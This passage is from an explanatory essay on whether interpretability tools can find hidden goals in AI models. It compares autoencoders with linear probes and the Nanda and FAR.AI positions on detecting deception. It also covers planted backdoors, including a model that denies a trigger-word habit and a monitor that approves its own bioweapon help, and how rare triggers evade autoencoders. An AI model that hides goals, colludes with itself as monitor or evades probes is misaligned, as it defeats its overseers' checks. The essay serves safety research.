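The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. About 20 features together fitted them well, but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the new prompts when it was trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

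The autoencoder helped find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether they ended in a bracket. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple baselines could detect such problems about as well. Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research a lower priority but kept the tool for investigating puzzling behaviour.

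These results count against one way of decomposing activations, but not against access to a model's internals, since a linear probe needs activations too. A probe does not explain how the model uses the information the probe detects, so it meets only the broad definition of mechanistic work. Harmful requests are also an easy case because researchers can label thousands of them. Examples of a model pursuing a secret goal are much harder to obtain.

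### Can internal methods detect deception?

In May 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. It criticises the argument, which he once accepted, that safety must depend on interpretability because a deceptive AI can fake its outputs but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda agrees that outputs can mislead, but says the argument overlooks equally serious problems with internal methods, including superposition and the errors of existing tools. He doubts that either approach can provide high reliability for systems far more intelligent than people, and suggests that this would mean perhaps a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He is not very confident in this forecast, since a new way of training models or research by advanced AI could change it.

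Nanda does not recommend abandoning the field. Internal evidence can still catch failures that other methods miss, as long as the methods don't all fail in the same cases. He would combine it with black-box methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning or asking many copies of the model the same question and looking for inconsistencies. He later told 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to probes because they are simple and work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites the Sonnet 4.5 experiments as a case where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

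FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* is more hopeful about internal methods. It argues that a model could learn to answer "no" to "Are you misaligned?" by reflex, but that strategic deception requires more. To keep a false story consistent, or to lie only when it is unlikely to be caught, a model probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding the truth. A probe could detect these representations. It would also have no goals of its own, so the model could not persuade it or collude with it. FAR.AI built a language model that monitors other models' replies accurately but approves its own when they help with bioweapons.

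Another FAR.AI model always uses the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and convincingly denies this unless the user supplies a password. This shows that questioning a model about its goals can fail, but an auditor who read enough of the physics answers might still notice the habit. FAR.AI also cites the failure of the black-box team in Anthropic's auditing game, which is weak support because that team lacked the training data as well as access to the model's internals.

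The two sides differ mainly over how well probes will generalise and whether models will learn to evade them. A probe trained on simple lies may respond to something that only accompanies them, such as an unusual topic, and then miss a more elaborate deception. FAR.AI accepts that testing how well probes generalise needs much larger experiments. On evasion, it argues that ordinary training puts less pressure on a model's internal representations than on its outputs, and that the model cannot easily suppress representations it needs for other purposes. AuditBench does not resolve the disagreement because, although its best tools were black-box, it did not include linear probes trained to detect lies. Both sides recommend combining the two kinds of method, and FAR.AI does not claim that probes already meet anything like Nanda's standard.

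### Why absence is hard to prove

An auditor can test a suspicious feature by intervening on it, but one who finds no such feature still has to show that the search would have found a hidden goal if there had been one. Current tools leave much of a network undescribed, which makes this hard to show. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data where those features were known. Gurnee and colleagues likewise find that their lens cannot read most of a model's features.

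An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well overall and still miss a rare feature. Suppose the squared length of a layer's activations averages 100, and a feature that detects a rare trigger adds another 100 whenever it is active. If the feature is active on one token in 100,000, it accounts for about 0.001% of the total. An autoencoder that missed it completely would have almost the same reconstruction error as one that captured it, so training does little to make the autoencoder learn the feature.

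Internal methods do have one advantage over input attribution here. In the chatbot with a hidden trigger, the internal variable that measures how closely a prompt resembles the trigger may rise on ordinary prompts without affecting the reply. A researcher could then discover the variable even though every attribution score looks normal. But if the variable stays at zero on all the prompts examined, autoencoders, probes and the Jacobian lens cannot reveal it either, since they all take activations as input. The trigger would still be in the weights, but researchers have proved facts about a network's behaviour on all inputs only for very small networks.

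One commenter on Nanda's post suggested running only the part of the model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the remaining 0.1%, along with any deception hidden there. Another replied that explanations so far accounted for at most about 20–50% of even the small parts of a model they covered. Others objected that the description itself can carry unwanted information, because features may not mean quite what their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues tried to build a replacement model from describable parts, but its predictions often differed from the original's on their test prompts.

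A failed search can still be evidence against a hidden behaviour if researchers know how often the same search succeeds on models with planted goals. Suppose an auditor gives a 10% probability that a model has a hidden behaviour, then checks all ten of an investigator's guesses and confirms none. If the investigator finds 86.6% of such behaviours, as the best tool did on the easiest models in AuditBench, the probability falls to about 1.5%. If it finds 22.2%, the average over all tools on the hardest models, the probability falls only to about 8%. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their training methods best matches the difficulty of auditing future frontier models.
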